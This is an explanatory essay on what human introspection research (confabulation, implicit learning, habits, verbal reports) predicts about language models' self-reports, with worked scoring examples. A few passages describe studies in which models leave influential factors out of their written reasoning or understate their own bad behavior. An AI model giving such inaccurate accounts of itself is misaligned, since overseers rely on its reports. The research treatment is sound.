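# What research on human introspection predicts about language models' reports of their own behavior

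## What is being compared, and what does the comparison predict?

A self-report is anything a person or a language model says about its own behavior, reasons or inner states, whether or not it is true. Psychologists have long compared people's self-reports with what those people did. The results suggest a rough pattern in which people can often state a rule they learned on purpose, but often give wrong reasons when something less obvious influenced them. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also answer questions about themselves, and researchers have begun checking those answers in the last few years. If the human pattern also holds for models, it would help predict which of their own tendencies they can put into words. This prediction is an inference from two literatures, not an established result, though a few people work on both. The psychologist Adam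 Morris, for instance, co-wrote a large study of how well people know their own choices and a similar study of models.

A hypothetical loan officer has three tendencies. She turns down anyone whose debt payments exceed 40 percent of income, a limit she learned from the bank's manual. She opens every file at the employment page, a routine she once had a reason for and now follows without thinking. She also approves applicants with certain surnames slightly more often than equally qualified applicants with other surnames.

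The preference for some names also occurs in real lending. Hanson, Hawley and colleagues (2016), in *Discrimination in mortgage lending*, e-mailed requests for information to mortgage loan originators, varying the client's race and credit score. They found that, on net, 1.8% of the originators discriminated by not replying. Being African American lowered a client's chance of a response about as much as having a credit score 71 points lower. Such an effect is detectable across many e-mails but may not be visible in any single one.

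Of the three, the officer can most easily report the manual's rule, since she had the words before she had the behavior. It is less clear whether she can report her routine. Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, argued that practice automates a process, so that its intermediate steps no longer pass through short-term memory and a person can no longer report them. Yet people do know many of their habits by observing their own behavior. *Creature of Habit* presents a questionnaire on which people describe their own routines and automatic tendencies, even though a habit, once acquired, needs no goal to drive it. So the officer can probably say that she starts with the employment page, but may struggle to say what she looks for there. She seems least likely to report her lean toward certain names. Asked why she approved an applicant, she will mention income or a steady job.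 She could still be conscious of the lean, though. Wilson and Dunn (2004), in *Self-Knowledge*, note that some researchers define implicit attitudes by a lack of awareness, while others hold that the attitude itself is usually conscious and only hard to control.

### Introspection and confabulation

Introspection is self-report that is accurate because it draws on the process it describes, rather than on general knowledge or outside observation. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a song. A person who hears a song playing in her head and reports it is introspecting. If she instead infers that the song is playing in her head because she has noticed herself humming it, her report is still correct, but it isn't introspection.

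Researchers disagree about what counts as introspection in AI systems. One proposal counts any accurate self-description if the internal state it describes helped to cause it. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) argue in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* that this is too broad. Suppose an experimenter takes a sleeping man's temperature and shows him the thermometer when he wakes. He correctly says that he has a fever, and his temperature helped to cause that report, but he learned of it from the thermometer rather than by introspection. Song and colleagues therefore require privileged access, meaning that the system must learn about its internal states by a process more reliable than any an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less.

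*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) adds the condition that the system must also represent its own states as states, as a person does when thinking "I was only guessing". An alarm that prints "my activations were altered" whenever some internal quantity passes a threshold would be accurate and would have access that outsiders lack, but it would not represent anything about itself in this sense. This stricter condition is hard to test from answers alone, and most of the experiments on models address the weaker one.

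A confabulation is a sincere but false account of why one did something, based on what seems plausible. The idea owes much to *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977), which concluded that people explain their behavior largely from theories about what would plausibly cause it. For a model, "sincere" can mean little more than that there is no evidence of an attempt to deceive. A confabulated answer can match an introspective one word for word, so researchers need an independent measure of what caused the behavior.

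### How a language model gets its tendencies

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In pretraining, developers have the model predict each next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous body of text. After each batch of predictions, the training program adjusts the parameters to make the words that actually came next slightly more likely. The model learns grammar, facts and styles of argument this way, along with associations that no developer chose. For example, if the text links certain surnames with wealth or reliability, the model can learn that link.

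Fine-tuning trains the finished model further on a smaller set of examples, often requests paired with the desired replies. A bank could fine-tune a model on 5,000 old loan files, each marked "approve" or "reject" with no reason given. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a person or a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A score gives the model even less explanation than an example does.

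None of these stages requires anyone to state a rule. The nearest counterpart to the bank's manual is an instruction in the prompt, the text that the model receives with the application. A model whose prompt includes the 40 percent limit can report the limit by repeating it. The officer's routine loosely corresponds to a response that fine-tuning has strongly reinforced, and her lean toward certain names loosely corresponds to a faint association from pretraining. Whether a model can report these last two kinds of tendency is the open question.

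The model can also answer without drawing on its own workings, because its training text contains a great deal about how lenders decide and how AI systems behave. A model that had never processed a loan application could still give a fluent and sensible account of how it would weigh one.

### One decision or a general tendency

Ericsson and Simon distinguish people's reports on a particular event, such as why they turned down an applicant, from their general reports, such as how they decide on applications. A good answer to one kind of question does not guarantee a good answer to the other. A report on a particular event can draw on memory of that event. To give a general report, a person may recite a procedure they know, generalize from a few remembered cases, redo a few cases and observe what happens, or rely on general knowledge of how the task ought to be done. Only the last method has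 no connection with what the person did, and the listener often cannot tell which method the person used.

Unlike a person, a model without added memory starts each conversation with no record of earlier ones, so it cannot generalize from remembered cases. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) had models make choices in some conversations and describe their preferences in others, so the models could not infer their preferences from their past choices. An accurate description had to come from something in the parameters, from working through a case internally, or from a lucky guess.

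Studies of a model's written reasoning, the step-by-step text it produces before an answer, mostly concern single decisions. In *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), a model acts as a loan officer and approves or rejects applications from a synthetic set of 2,500. The method looks for factors that shift the decisions by a statistically significant amount but that the written reasoning rarely or never mentions. It can show that a model left surnames out of its reasons, but not that the model would answer "no" if asked whether surnames affect its decisions. Plunkett and colleagues also distinguish studies of written reasoning, which test what models volunteer, from their own experiments, which test what models can report when asked. A model might leave a factor out of its reasoning but report its influence correctly when asked. It could also mention a factor in case after case and still misjudge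 how much that factor counts overall.

The studies of people differ in a similar way. In one experiment that Nisbett and Wilson describe, participants read a single job application and rated how each of several details had affected their judgment of the applicant. Morris and colleagues had each participant make 100 choices and describe the preferences behind all of them. Some of the apparent conflict between pessimists and optimists about human self-knowledge may arise because researchers asked participants different questions.

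### Two ways to carry the human pattern over

The human pattern gives no single prediction about models, because the officer's rule differs from her lean toward certain names in two ways. She learned the rule from explicit words but picked up the lean without anyone stating it. The rule is also narrow and easy to name, while the lean is slight and spread over thousands of decisions. Either difference could explain why she can report the rule but not the lean.

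A model trained only on examples is like an apprentice who sits beside an experienced officer for a year and learns to decide as she does without ever hearing the rule. If how well a model can report a tendency depends on how it learned that tendency, such a model should report its tendency badly, however simple the tendency is.

Suppose instead that how well a model reports a tendency depends on what kind of tendency it is. "Always prefers the riskier option" is a single behavior with a ready name, much like an entry in the manual, so a model with that tendency should report it well even if it learned from examples alone.

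| Tendency | Prediction from how it was learned | Prediction from its shape |
|---|---|---|
| A limit stated in the prompt | Reported well | Reported well |
| One narrow behavior, trained in through bare examples | Reported badly | Reported well |
| A slight lean left over from pretraining | Reported badly | Reported badly |

The two mappings differ in the middle row, and researchers can create such cases by fine-tuning. Because they choose the behavior, they know what a correct description would be. The early evidence from fine-tuning favors shape. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that models fine-tuned to take risks can describe themselves as risk-taking. But models don't always succeed. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) says they "can sometimes articulate" policies and classification rules they have learned implicitly.

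Both mappings have a weakness. People who see only examples sometimes work out the rule, follow it deliberately, and can state it. The mapping by learning therefore depends on whether fine-tuning is more like absorbing a manner or working out a rule, and the format of the training data doesn't show which. The mapping by shape lacks an agreed measure of shape. A taste for risk takes one word to describe but can affect thousands of unlike decisions, while a set of five numerical preferences about loans applies to one narrow task but takes five numbers to state. Without a measure fixed in advance, researchers could easily call a tendency "narrow" after finding that a model can report it.

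### Scoring a self-report

To say that a model reports its tendencies well or badly, researchers need a number. A common method, which Morris and colleagues used with people and Plunkett and colleagues with models, starts from many choices between two options that differ on several attributes. A statistical procedure then finds the weights that best account for the choices. In its simplest form it assumes that the probability of choosing option A over option B is

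P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), where s = w₁(a₁ − b₁) + w₂(a₂ − b₂) + …

Here a₁ and b₁ are the two options' values on the first attribute, and w₁ is that attribute's weight. A large positive weight means that a higher value makes the chooser much more likely to pick an option, and a negative weight means that a higher value makes the chooser less likely to pick it. The fitted weights estimate, from the choices alone, how much each attribute counted. The researchers then ask the chooser how much each attribute counted and compare the answers with the fitted weights.

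Plunkett and colleagues gave their models arbitrary preferences, with each of five target weights drawn at random between −100 and +100. The training data contained choices that followed the weights but never the weights themselves. An invented case in the same format, with a model choosing which of two applicants should get a loan, might look like this:

| Attribute of the applicant | Fitted weight | Model's report | Common-sense guess |
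|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 80 | 60 | 70 |
| Length of credit history | −40 | −20 | 50 |
| Savings | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Years in present job | 60 | 50 | 30 |
| Size of down payment | −70 | −40 | 60 |

This model favors applicants with short credit histories and small down payments, which no sensible bank would do. The usual score is the Pearson correlation, r, which runs from −1 to +1 and measures how closely two lists rise and fall together:

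r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²]

The fitted weights average 8 and the reports average 16. Subtracting each average from its values, multiplying the pairs and adding the products gives a numerator of 11,060. The denominator is about 11,211, so r is about 0.99. For the common-sense guess, the numerator is −400 and the denominator is about 4,035. Its r is therefore about −0.10, which makes it useless as a description of this lender, though it would describe an ordinary one reasonably well.

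The reported weights are wrong despite their correlation of 0.99 with the actual ones. Four of the five are too close to zero, and the fifth, for savings, is too large. Correlation can stay high despite such errors as long as the overall order and relative spacing of the weights are preserved. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026), which asked models to predict how often they would behave in certain ways, therefore adds two other measures. The mean absolute error is the average distance between report and fact, here 20 points. The signed bias is the average error with its direction included, so it can reveal a model that consistently understates its bad behavior. It suits rates, which cannot fall below zero, better than weights, which can be positive or negative. In the loan example, the signed bias is +8, although the reported weights are on average 12 points too small in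 size.

### Why a high score still needs an observer

Suppose instead that the fitted weights had been 80, 40, 30, 20 and 70, all positive, as a conventional lender's might be. The same common-sense guess would then correlate with them at about 0.98. Someone who had never seen the model make a choice would score almost perfectly, and so would a model that repeated what lenders usually care about. A high correlation is evidence of introspection only if someone without inside access could not have matched it.

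Nisbett and Wilson made this their criterion for awareness, and the job-application experiment shows why it is needed. Participants' reports of what had affected their ratings of the applicant's intelligence correlated with the true effects at 0.94. The judgments of other people, who had not read an application and had only heard the factors described, correlated with the true effects at 0.98.

Researchers have built observer controls in several ways. Morris and colleagues showed each observer all the choices that one participant had made and paid the observer for accuracy. Participants still described their own weights better than observers did, with average correlations higher by 0.17 for rental homes and 0.25 for movies. Plunkett and colleagues used random weights, which could not be guessed from common sense, and also asked the models the questions before fine-tuning. The models' answers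 then correlated with the weights later trained into them at only 0.10 and −0.01, compared with 0.54 and 0.50 after fine-tuning.

Blandfort and Pawar tested whether models' predictions depended on whom the question was about. When models saw the exact test items and predicted their own behavior, their predictions correlated with that behavior at 0.24 on average. Their answers to the same question about "capable AI agents in general" correlated with it at 0.28, and other models' answers about themselves did so at 0.35. The self-reports therefore did not reflect special knowledge of the model that gave them. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a broad overview, describes the results of other tests of privileged access as mixed. In one, a model fine-tuned to predict its own behavior did so better than a second model trained on records of that behavior. In another, models' judgments about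 grammar tracked their own internal probabilities no better than other models' judgments did.

Outperforming an observer also doesn't show where a model's knowledge came from. Singh and colleagues point out that the accurate reports in Plunkett's experiments may reflect stored self-knowledge, without the model monitoring its decision as it happens. Similarly, the loan officer can quote the manual's 40 percent limit from memory whether or not she applied it to the file in front of her.

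## Which of the things they have learned can people put into words?

The loan officer can quote the 40 percent limit because the manual gave it to her in words. People learn many other things only from examples. A trainee radiologist looks at X-rays, guesses which ones show a tumor and finds out whether the guess was right. Ashby and Valentin (2017) point out in *Multiple Systems of Perceptual Category Learning* that even experts only partly succeed in describing how they make these decisions. To find out which lessons people can put into words, psychologists have participants learn invented categories by trial and error, because the experimenters then know the correct description in advance.

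### Rules and diagonal boundaries

In a typical experiment, the participant sees a disc of dark and light stripes on a screen, presses a key to assign it to category A or B, and is told whether the answer was correct. This often continues for several hundred rounds. The discs vary in the width and tilt of their stripes. In the simplest rule task, discs with narrow stripes belong to A and discs with wide stripes belong to B, whatever their tilt.

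In a combined-dimension task, which researchers call an information-integration task, the answer depends on the narrowness of the stripes and their angle together. In one such task, narrowness (x) and angle (y) are each on a scale from 0 to 100, and a disc belongs to A whenever y > x. A disc with an angle of 60 belongs to A if its narrowness is 50, but to B if its narrowness is 70. No fixed cutoff on either property separates the categories. Although the formula is short, narrowness and angle share no unit, so "more angled than narrow" means little to someone looking at a disc.

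On a graph of the discs' two properties, the boundary between the categories is parallel to an axis in the rule task and diagonal in the combined-dimension task. One set of discs is essentially the other rotated by 45 degrees. The two tasks would be equally easy for a standard statistical classification program, but adults learn the rule task much faster.

In *Feedback can be superior to observational training*, Edmunds, Milton and Wills had eighty people sort 600 lines that varied in length and tilt. Half had to learn a two-part rule, with short, upright lines in one category and all other lines in the other. The rest had to learn a diagonal boundary, which combined length and tilt. Both tasks depended on both properties, and the two groups ended up about equally accurate. Participants then reported on a questionnaire whether they had used a strategy and, if so, described it in words or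 drawings. Of those in the rule task who reported a strategy, 44.8% gave the correct rule. Nobody in the diagonal task gave a correct description, although the researchers would have accepted "the line was longer than it was upright" or even an appeal to overall similarity.

Both groups learned their categories from labels alone, much as a model learns from loan files marked "approve" or "reject". The difference in what people could say therefore came from the structure of the categories. This supports the idea that people can report a narrow, easily named tendency even when they learned it from examples. In humans, though, the effect of structure is hard to separate from the effect of how people learn the categories, because a simple rule is also easier to work out and follow on purpose.

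Morris and colleagues found that people can report fairly well how they weigh the attributes of a rental home, so people can put a decision into words even when it combines several factors. The attributes of a home have names, and often numbers, before anyone starts choosing.

People can describe the categories wrongly and still describe their own strategy accurately. Of the people who reported a strategy in the combined-dimension task, 14 had made choices that best fit a rule about a single property. Eight of the 14 said they had relied on a single property, and their reports may have been accurate. People keep using such rules because they work fairly well. *Supervisory control of declarative and procedural responding* presents a typical combined-dimension task in which the diagonal boundary sorts 598 of 600 items correctly and the best single-property rule sorts 82% correctly.

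Another 12 people in the same task made choices that best fit a diagonal boundary. All of them described some other strategy, and half described a two-part rule. They may have confabulated. But the statistical evidence that people in this task used a diagonal boundary instead of a two-part rule was weak, so some of the 12 may have described their strategy accurately.

### Telling people the answer

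If diagonal strategies are hard to put into words, then describing one to people should not help them learn it. Rosedahl, Serota and Ashby (2021), in *When instructions don't help*, tested this with 58 students and 600 striped discs. Some students heard the best strategy beforehand and saw a reminder after every mistake. In the rule task, the strategy was to answer A if the lines were "thick and tilted". In the combined-dimension task, it was to answer A if they were "more thick than tilted". The other students got only the feedback. The table gives accuracy over the last 50 discs.

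| Task | Told the strategy | Not told |
|---|---|---|
| Two-part rule | 82% | 65% |
| Combined dimensions | 80% | 80% |

The groups had only 13 to 16 students each because the pandemic cut the experiment short. Still, the difference in the rule task was large. In the combined-dimension task, students who saw the right sentence after each error sorted no better than students who never saw it.

In the rule task, only 3 of the 13 students who had to discover the two-part rule were using a rule of that form by the end, compared with 13 of the 14 who heard it in advance. Most people who could use a rule may fail to discover it, even if it is easy to state. When Edmunds and colleagues made their own two-part rule easier to learn, and asked participants to write instructions that would let someone else copy their responses, 62.5% described the rule correctly.

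### Does the difference require two kinds of learning?

Ashby and his colleagues explain such results with a theory called COVIS, short for "competition between verbal and implicit systems". According to the theory, one system in the brain forms a hypothesis, such as "narrow stripes mean A", holds it in working memory and drops it when feedback contradicts it. The other gradually links what a person sees to a response, and needs prompt feedback to do so. The hypothesis-testing system can learn only categories that a fairly simple rule separates. When no such rule works well enough, the slower system takes over, and the person learns to tell the categories apart without ever having put into words how they do it.

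Several findings fit this account. *One Giant Leap for Categorizers* shows that people who discover a rule often improve in a sudden jump, as one would expect if they had hit on the right hypothesis. *Within-category discontinuity interacts with verbal rule complexity in perceptual category learning* (2007) reports that making the verbal rule more complicated hurt learning in rule tasks but not in combined-dimension tasks. Pigeons, which probably test no hypotheses, learn both kinds of task at the same rate.

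Macaques and capuchin monkeys cannot state a rule, but like people they learn the rule task faster. Ashby and Valentin speculate that the advantage comes from being able to attend to one property and ignore the rest. If they are right, people can state the rule because they have singled out the relevant property, and language only lets them tell others what they have learned.

Critics doubt that there are two systems. The combined-dimension task requires attention to two properties and the simplest rule task to only one, so it may just be harder. Edmunds, Milton and Wills removed that difference by using a two-part rule, and one of the theory's predicted effects disappeared. *The effect of deferring feedback on rule-based and information-integration category learning* (Edmunds, Carpenter and colleagues, 2025) reports a later series of experiments. When participants received feedback only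 after every six trials, accuracy in the combined-dimension task fell from 82% to 71%, while accuracy with a one-property rule hardly changed (85% and 84%). The delay hurt performance with a two-part rule about as much as with a diagonal boundary when the stimuli were simple lines, but less when they were patches of dots. Edmunds, Carpenter and colleagues conclude that their results do not fit easily with either account.

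This dispute is about how people learn, and it has little effect on the evidence about self-report. Critics of the two-system theory found the largest difference in what participants could say, 44.8% versus zero.

### Hidden grammars and a sugar factory

Participants in these experiments know that there are categories to find, but Arthur Reber's *Implicit Learning of Artificial Grammars* (1967) studied people who did not know that there was anything to learn. Reber generated strings of letters from an artificial grammar, a diagram of points joined by arrows, with a letter on each arrow. Any path along the arrows from the entrance to the exit spells a grammatical string. In a much simplified version, a grammatical string might be T, any number of Ps, then S, or V, any number of Xs, then S. TPPS and VXS would then be grammatical, but TXS would not.

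Reber had participants memorize a set of grammatical strings as if for a memory test. He then told them that the strings followed rules and asked them to sort new strings into grammatical and ungrammatical ones. They were right about 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, but could say little about the rules. Similarly, many people can hear that a sentence in their native language is wrong before they can explain why.

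Dianne Berry and Donald Broadbent used a task in which people act on a system and watch it respond. In *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge* (1984), participants managed a simulated sugar factory. On each turn they chose the number of workers, and they tried to keep output at 9,000 tons. The computer calculated the output from a formula they never saw:

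new output = 2 × workforce − previous output + a random −1, 0 or 1

Output is measured in thousands of tons and the workforce in hundreds. Suppose the factory has just made 6,000 tons and the manager hires 900 workers. Leaving out the random part, the next output is 2 × 9 − 6 = 12, or 12,000 tons. If the manager keeps 900 workers, output drops to 2 × 9 − 12 = 6, or 6,000 tons, and then rises to 12,000 again. A manager who does not suspect that past output matters will see the same staffing level produce two very different results.

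Practice made participants better at running the factory but no better at answering questions about how it worked. Verbal instruction improved their answers, but it improved their control only when they also had to talk through their decisions as they practiced. Similarly, telling the students who sorted discs the strategy for the diagonal boundary had not helped them. In both tasks, people could have either the skill or a correct description of the task without the other.

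### Did the questions miss what people knew?

The main objection to these studies is that participants consciously knew more than the questions brought out. In *A Case of Syntactical Learning and Judgment* (1984), Don Dulany, Richard Carlson and Gerald Dewey repeated the grammar task, but also had participants mark the letters they thought made each test string grammatical or ungrammatical. The researchers treated each mark as a rule, such as "strings that start with TP are good", and calculated how often it would give the right answer across the test. These rules accounted for how well participants had sorted the strings. On this view, participants had conscious knowledge of parts of the grammar, much of it imperfect, which an open question about "the rules" failed to bring out.

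David Shanks and Mark St. John turned the objection into two general requirements in *Characteristics of Dissociable Human Learning Systems* (1994). Researchers must ask for the information that produced the performance, and their test must be sensitive enough to detect whatever conscious knowledge is there. Shanks and St. John argued that studies claiming unconscious learning had generally failed one requirement or the other. For example, a person who sorts strings by familiar letter pairs may truthfully deny knowing any grammar. In 1990, Pierre Perruchet and Chantal Pacteau found that people who had studied only pairs of letters, and never a whole string, sorted new strings nearly as well as people trained in the usual way, which makes this a realistic possibility.

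The same criticism applies to the sugar factory. A manager could do well by remembering that hiring 700 workers succeeded the last time output stood at 6,000 tons. Questions about other situations would then fail to reveal what the manager knew. Zoltan Dienes and Richard Fahey found in 1995 that people controlled such a system best in the specific situations they had already handled successfully.

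Reber and his colleagues answered Dulany in 1985 that the marking task could have produced the rules. Participants had to mark something in every string, including strings they had judged on a vague feeling, and they might have picked letters that seemed to justify the judgment. The marks would then be confabulations that happened to fit. Other defenders of implicit learning turned to a different test, in which participants say how confident they are in each answer. Dienes and colleagues found in 1995 that people could sort strings better than chance even when they believed they were guessing, so they had knowledge that affected their answers without knowing they had it.

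Who is right matters a great deal for theories of consciousness, but less for anyone who has to rely on self-reports. Reber's participants gave an uninformative answer to an ordinary question, even if a sharper question would have drawn out more. The critics add that failure to answer one question is weak evidence of ignorance. A language model that gives no sensible answer to "What rule do you follow?" might still correctly report which of two options it tends to prefer.

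### What practice does to a stated rule

The learners discussed so far started without words for what they learned, but many skills are first taught in words. A driving instructor tells a student to press the clutch, shift, then release the clutch slowly, and for some weeks the student mutters the steps while carrying them out. Standard theories of skill hold that a beginner keeps such instructions in working memory and follows them one at a time, and that practice replaces them with procedures that don't need this step-by-step attention. Ericsson and Simon therefore expected people to lose the ability to report steps they had practiced.

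In *On the Fragility of Skilled Performance* (2001), Sian Beilock and Thomas Carr compared how experienced golfers and novices described their putting. After making a series of putts on an indoor green, the golfers wrote a general description of how to putt and an account of what they remembered of their last putt. The experts gave more detailed general descriptions than the novices but less detailed accounts of the particular putt, which Beilock and Carr called "expertise-induced amnesia". When the experts used an oddly bent and weighted putter, which forced them to pay attention to the stroke again, they remembered more of it.

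An expert golfer therefore loses the ability to describe the putt she just made, but she can still explain how to putt, because she remembers her lessons and has probably given some herself. Her explanation no longer depends on what her hands just did, so it could still sound right after her stroke had changed.

Some researchers doubt that experts need less thought. In *Cognitive Mediation of Putting*, Arsal, Eccles and Ericsson had golfers think aloud to test this view against accounts in which advanced skill relies on more thinking. The two views may describe different parts of a putt, since a golfer can think carefully about the slope of the green without knowing how she times her swing. Wilson and Dunn review evidence of a similar split in how people judge hills. After a long run, joggers say a hill is steeper than it is, but they can still tilt a board by hand to match its slope.

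Putting a practiced skill into words can also make people worse at it. Flegal and Anderson, in *Overthinking skilled motor performance*, had golfers learn a new putting task and then either describe their actions in detail or do an unrelated verbal exercise. Describing the task made it harder for the more skilled golfers to regain their earlier performance but did not affect the less skilled ones. Practice, then, tends to make human behavior harder to put into words, though further training on a behavior sometimes seems to make it easier for language models to report.

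### When a verbal report deserves trust

Ericsson and Simon used their account of short-term memory to set conditions for collecting reports. People should speak while they are doing the task, because afterward they forget some of their thoughts and invent others to fill the gaps. They should say what they are thinking without trying to explain it. The thoughts should already be in verbal form, because translating a picture or a feeling into words takes effort that may disturb the task. Finally, the process has to leave a trace in short-term memory, which automatic processes don't do. A question such as "Why did you reject this applicant?" breaks two of these conditions, because it comes after the decision and asks for an explanation.

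Russo, Johnson and Stephens (1989), in *The validity of verbal protocols*, tested whether reports are valid when the conditions are met. Twenty-four students solved anagrams, completed visual patterns, added three-digit numbers in their heads and chose between gambles. One gamble problem offered a 32% chance of $6.90 or a 54% chance of $4.30. The correct choice was the second, which is worth $2.32 on average, against $2.21 for the first. The researchers compared students who thought aloud with students who worked in silence.

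Ericsson and Simon's conditions imply that talking should not have affected accuracy on the anagrams and the gambles, which are already in words and numbers. Talking was more likely to interfere with the patterns, which are pictures, and with the addition, which fills up short-term memory. These predictions held for the anagrams, where talking made no reliable difference to accuracy, and for the addition, where it lowered accuracy by 14 percentage points. They failed for the patterns, where talking did not lower accuracy, and for the gambles, where it raised accuracy by 20 points. Thinking aloud had changed how students chose between the gambles, so their reports could not show how people choose in silence.

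Reports that students gave immediately after finishing a problem were worse than those they gave while working. In all four tasks, the later reports left out or made up a good deal by comparison, even though the students had no obvious motive to misreport. Russo and colleagues concluded that researchers should test each kind of report against evidence rather than trust it on the basis of a theory.

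### Habits and the reasons people give for them

The situation usually triggers a habit, although a habit often begins as a decision and so can look like a rule that a person has stopped rehearsing. *Habits and Goals in Human Behavior* (Wood, Mazar and Neal, 2021) describes habits as the automatic repetition, in a given context, of behavior that often brought rewards there in the past. *Habits in everyday life* (Wood, Quinn and Kashy, 2002) says that such actions take little thought to start or finish, and cites evidence that people's specific intentions predict them poorly.

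Neal, Wood and Drolet (2013) describe an experiment with regular runners. The runners recognized the words "running" and "jogging" faster after the name of the place where they usually ran, such as a forest or a gym, had flashed by too quickly for them to notice. Flashing the goals that they believed made them run, such as health or weight, had no such effect. The experiment measured word recognition rather than what makes people go for a run, but it showed that the runners' memories linked running to the place in a way that they did not link it to the stated reason.

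Asaf Mazar and Wendy Wood (2022) compared people's stated reasons with their behavior more directly in *Illusory Feelings, Elusive Habits*. One of their two studies followed 112 American college students who drank coffee. The students rated tiredness as about twice as important as habit in driving them to drink it, according to the researchers' article in The Conversation (2022). For the next week, they recorded their coffee drinking and tiredness every two hours. They were somewhat more likely to drink coffee when tired, but habit was an equally strong influence.

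Tiredness and routine are hard to separate in ordinary life, since someone who always has coffee at eight in the morning may also be tired then. The other study, an online experiment with 809 adults, avoids this problem because the researchers created the habit themselves. According to USC Today, some participants practiced pressing the key that would later mean "no" to a request for help. They then refused more often and attributed this to their mood. Across the two studies, the strength of the habit predicted behavior at least as well as inner states did, but people favored inner states when explaining their behavior.

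Participants kept making this mistake when the researchers rewarded accuracy, so it probably did not come from laziness or a wish to look thoughtful. They also made it about other people, which suggests they were relying on a general theory of why people act, in which moods and purposes count as reasons but habits do not. *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* suggests that people may hold this theory because planning takes conscious attention, so they notice their plans at work, whereas a habit can select an action without their noticing.

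*Reasons to Remain Critical About the Literature on Habits*, a commentary on a 2021 review by Wood, Mazar and Neal, argues that they dismissed goal-directed explanations of habitual behavior too easily. If coffee drinkers are pursuing alertness in a quick and practiced way, then "I was tired" is more accurate than it seems. This argument is weaker for the key-pressing experiment, where practice with a key changed the answers and there is no obvious lasting goal that would explain the change.

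People therefore report some facts about their habits better than others. They can usually say that they have a habit, as could a colleague who had watched them, but they may be wrong about why they still act on it. If someone asks the loan officer why she starts with the employment page, she will probably say that a steady job is the best sign of a good borrower. That may have been her reason once, but a more accurate answer today would be that the file was in front of her and she has always started there.

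The claim that people can describe what they have learned is defensible only for rules that they still hold in words and still consult when they act. Applied to language models, this gives reason to expect a good self-report about an instruction in the prompt, or about a trained tendency that the model has somehow come to represent as a rule. Strength or frequency alone is no reason to expect a good self-report about a trained behavior, since people's strongest routines are among those they explain worst.

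## When do people give wrong reasons for what they did?

The coffee drinkers overrated tiredness, which is the sort of reason people expect for drinking coffee. In 1977 Nisbett and Wilson argued that people explain most of their judgments and choices this way, by settling on a cause that sounds right. Part of their evidence came from older experiments in which people changed without noticing. In one, Goethals and Reckman recruited high-school students who favored busing pupils to integrate schools. Each small group discussed the issue with another student, who was secretly working for the researchers and argued hard against busing. Most of the group members ended up opposing it. The researchers then asked them what they had thought before the discussion, and warned that they would check the answers against an earlier questionnaire. On average, the students remembered having opposed busing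 all along.

### Four hidden influences

In their best-known experiment, Nisbett and Wilson posed as consumer researchers in a store and asked 52 passersby which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was of the best quality. People chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the interviewer asked whether it could have affected their choice, almost everyone said no, usually with a worried glance. The researchers found the effect of position by accident, while trying unsuccessfully to study smell.

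In a 1931 experiment, Norman Maier asked people to tie together the ends of two cords that hung from the ceiling of a cluttered room, too far apart for anyone holding one to reach the other. One solution is to tie a weight to one cord, set it swinging and catch it while holding the other. Most people could not find this solution on their own. After several minutes, Maier would walk past and casually set a cord in motion, and people then typically found the solution within 45 seconds. When he asked how the idea had come to them, they said things like "It just dawned on me." A psychology professor described picturing monkeys swinging from trees. Under persistent questioning, slightly less than a third mentioned the moving cord.

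Even that third may have been guessing. Maier had found that another hint, twirling a weight on a cord, was useless. Some participants saw this hint before the real one, and all of them credited the useless hint and denied that the real one had helped. A twirling weight looks more like the solution than a swaying cord does, so it makes a more convincing explanation.

In 1966 Nisbett and Stanley Schachter gave participants a series of increasingly strong electric shocks. Some first took a placebo pill that the researchers said would cause a pounding heart, trembling hands and a fluttering stomach, which are symptoms people usually report when they receive shocks. The researchers expected these participants to blame the pill for their symptoms and so tolerate stronger shocks. They accepted four times as much current as those who could blame only the shocks. When the interviewer asked one group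 of 12 why they had taken more than average, they typically gave answers such as having built radios as a teenager and perhaps having got used to shocks. Only 3 of the 12 said they had attributed their symptoms to the pill. After hearing the researchers' explanation, participants typically found it interesting and thought that many people probably did reason that way, but said that they themselves had not.

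In the last of the four experiments, Nisbett and Wilson had 81 students memorize a list of word pairs such as "ocean-moon". That pair was meant to make them think of Tide when they were later asked to name a detergent. Across eight such pairs, memorizing the pair doubled the share of students who gave the intended word, from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never mentioned them when explaining their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mothers used it, or that they liked the box.

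When Nisbett and Wilson asked directly about the word pairs, about a third of the students agreed that the pairs had probably had an effect. To see whether this was knowledge or guesswork, they divided the number of students who reported an influence by the number whom the pairs had probably influenced. Suppose 20 out of 100 students name Tide after learning the word pairs, and 10 out of 100 do so without them. The pairs then account for about 10 answers. If 5 students credit the pairs, the ratio is 50%, and if 20 do, it is 200%. The actual ratios ranged from 0% for some words to 244% for others, so the students' reports did not match the real effects.

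The calculation also shows a weakness in the evidence. If half of the students who named Tide would have named it anyway, some of those who mentioned the box or their mothers may have been right about why they named it. Nisbett and Wilson admitted that their hidden influences were often only one cause among several, and that participants may have been right to think another cause was more important. They also admitted that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly.

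Participants also credited influences that had no detectable effect. In one experiment, a power saw ran in the hallway while students watched a documentary. The noise did not detectably affect their ratings of the film, but 55% of those who heard it said that it had lowered at least one rating. In another, students read a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Of those whose version described the baby's messy crib, 86% said that the description had added to the emotional impact, but students whose version omitted it found the story just as moving. In both experiments, these participants named plausible causes rather than saying that they did not know what had influenced them.

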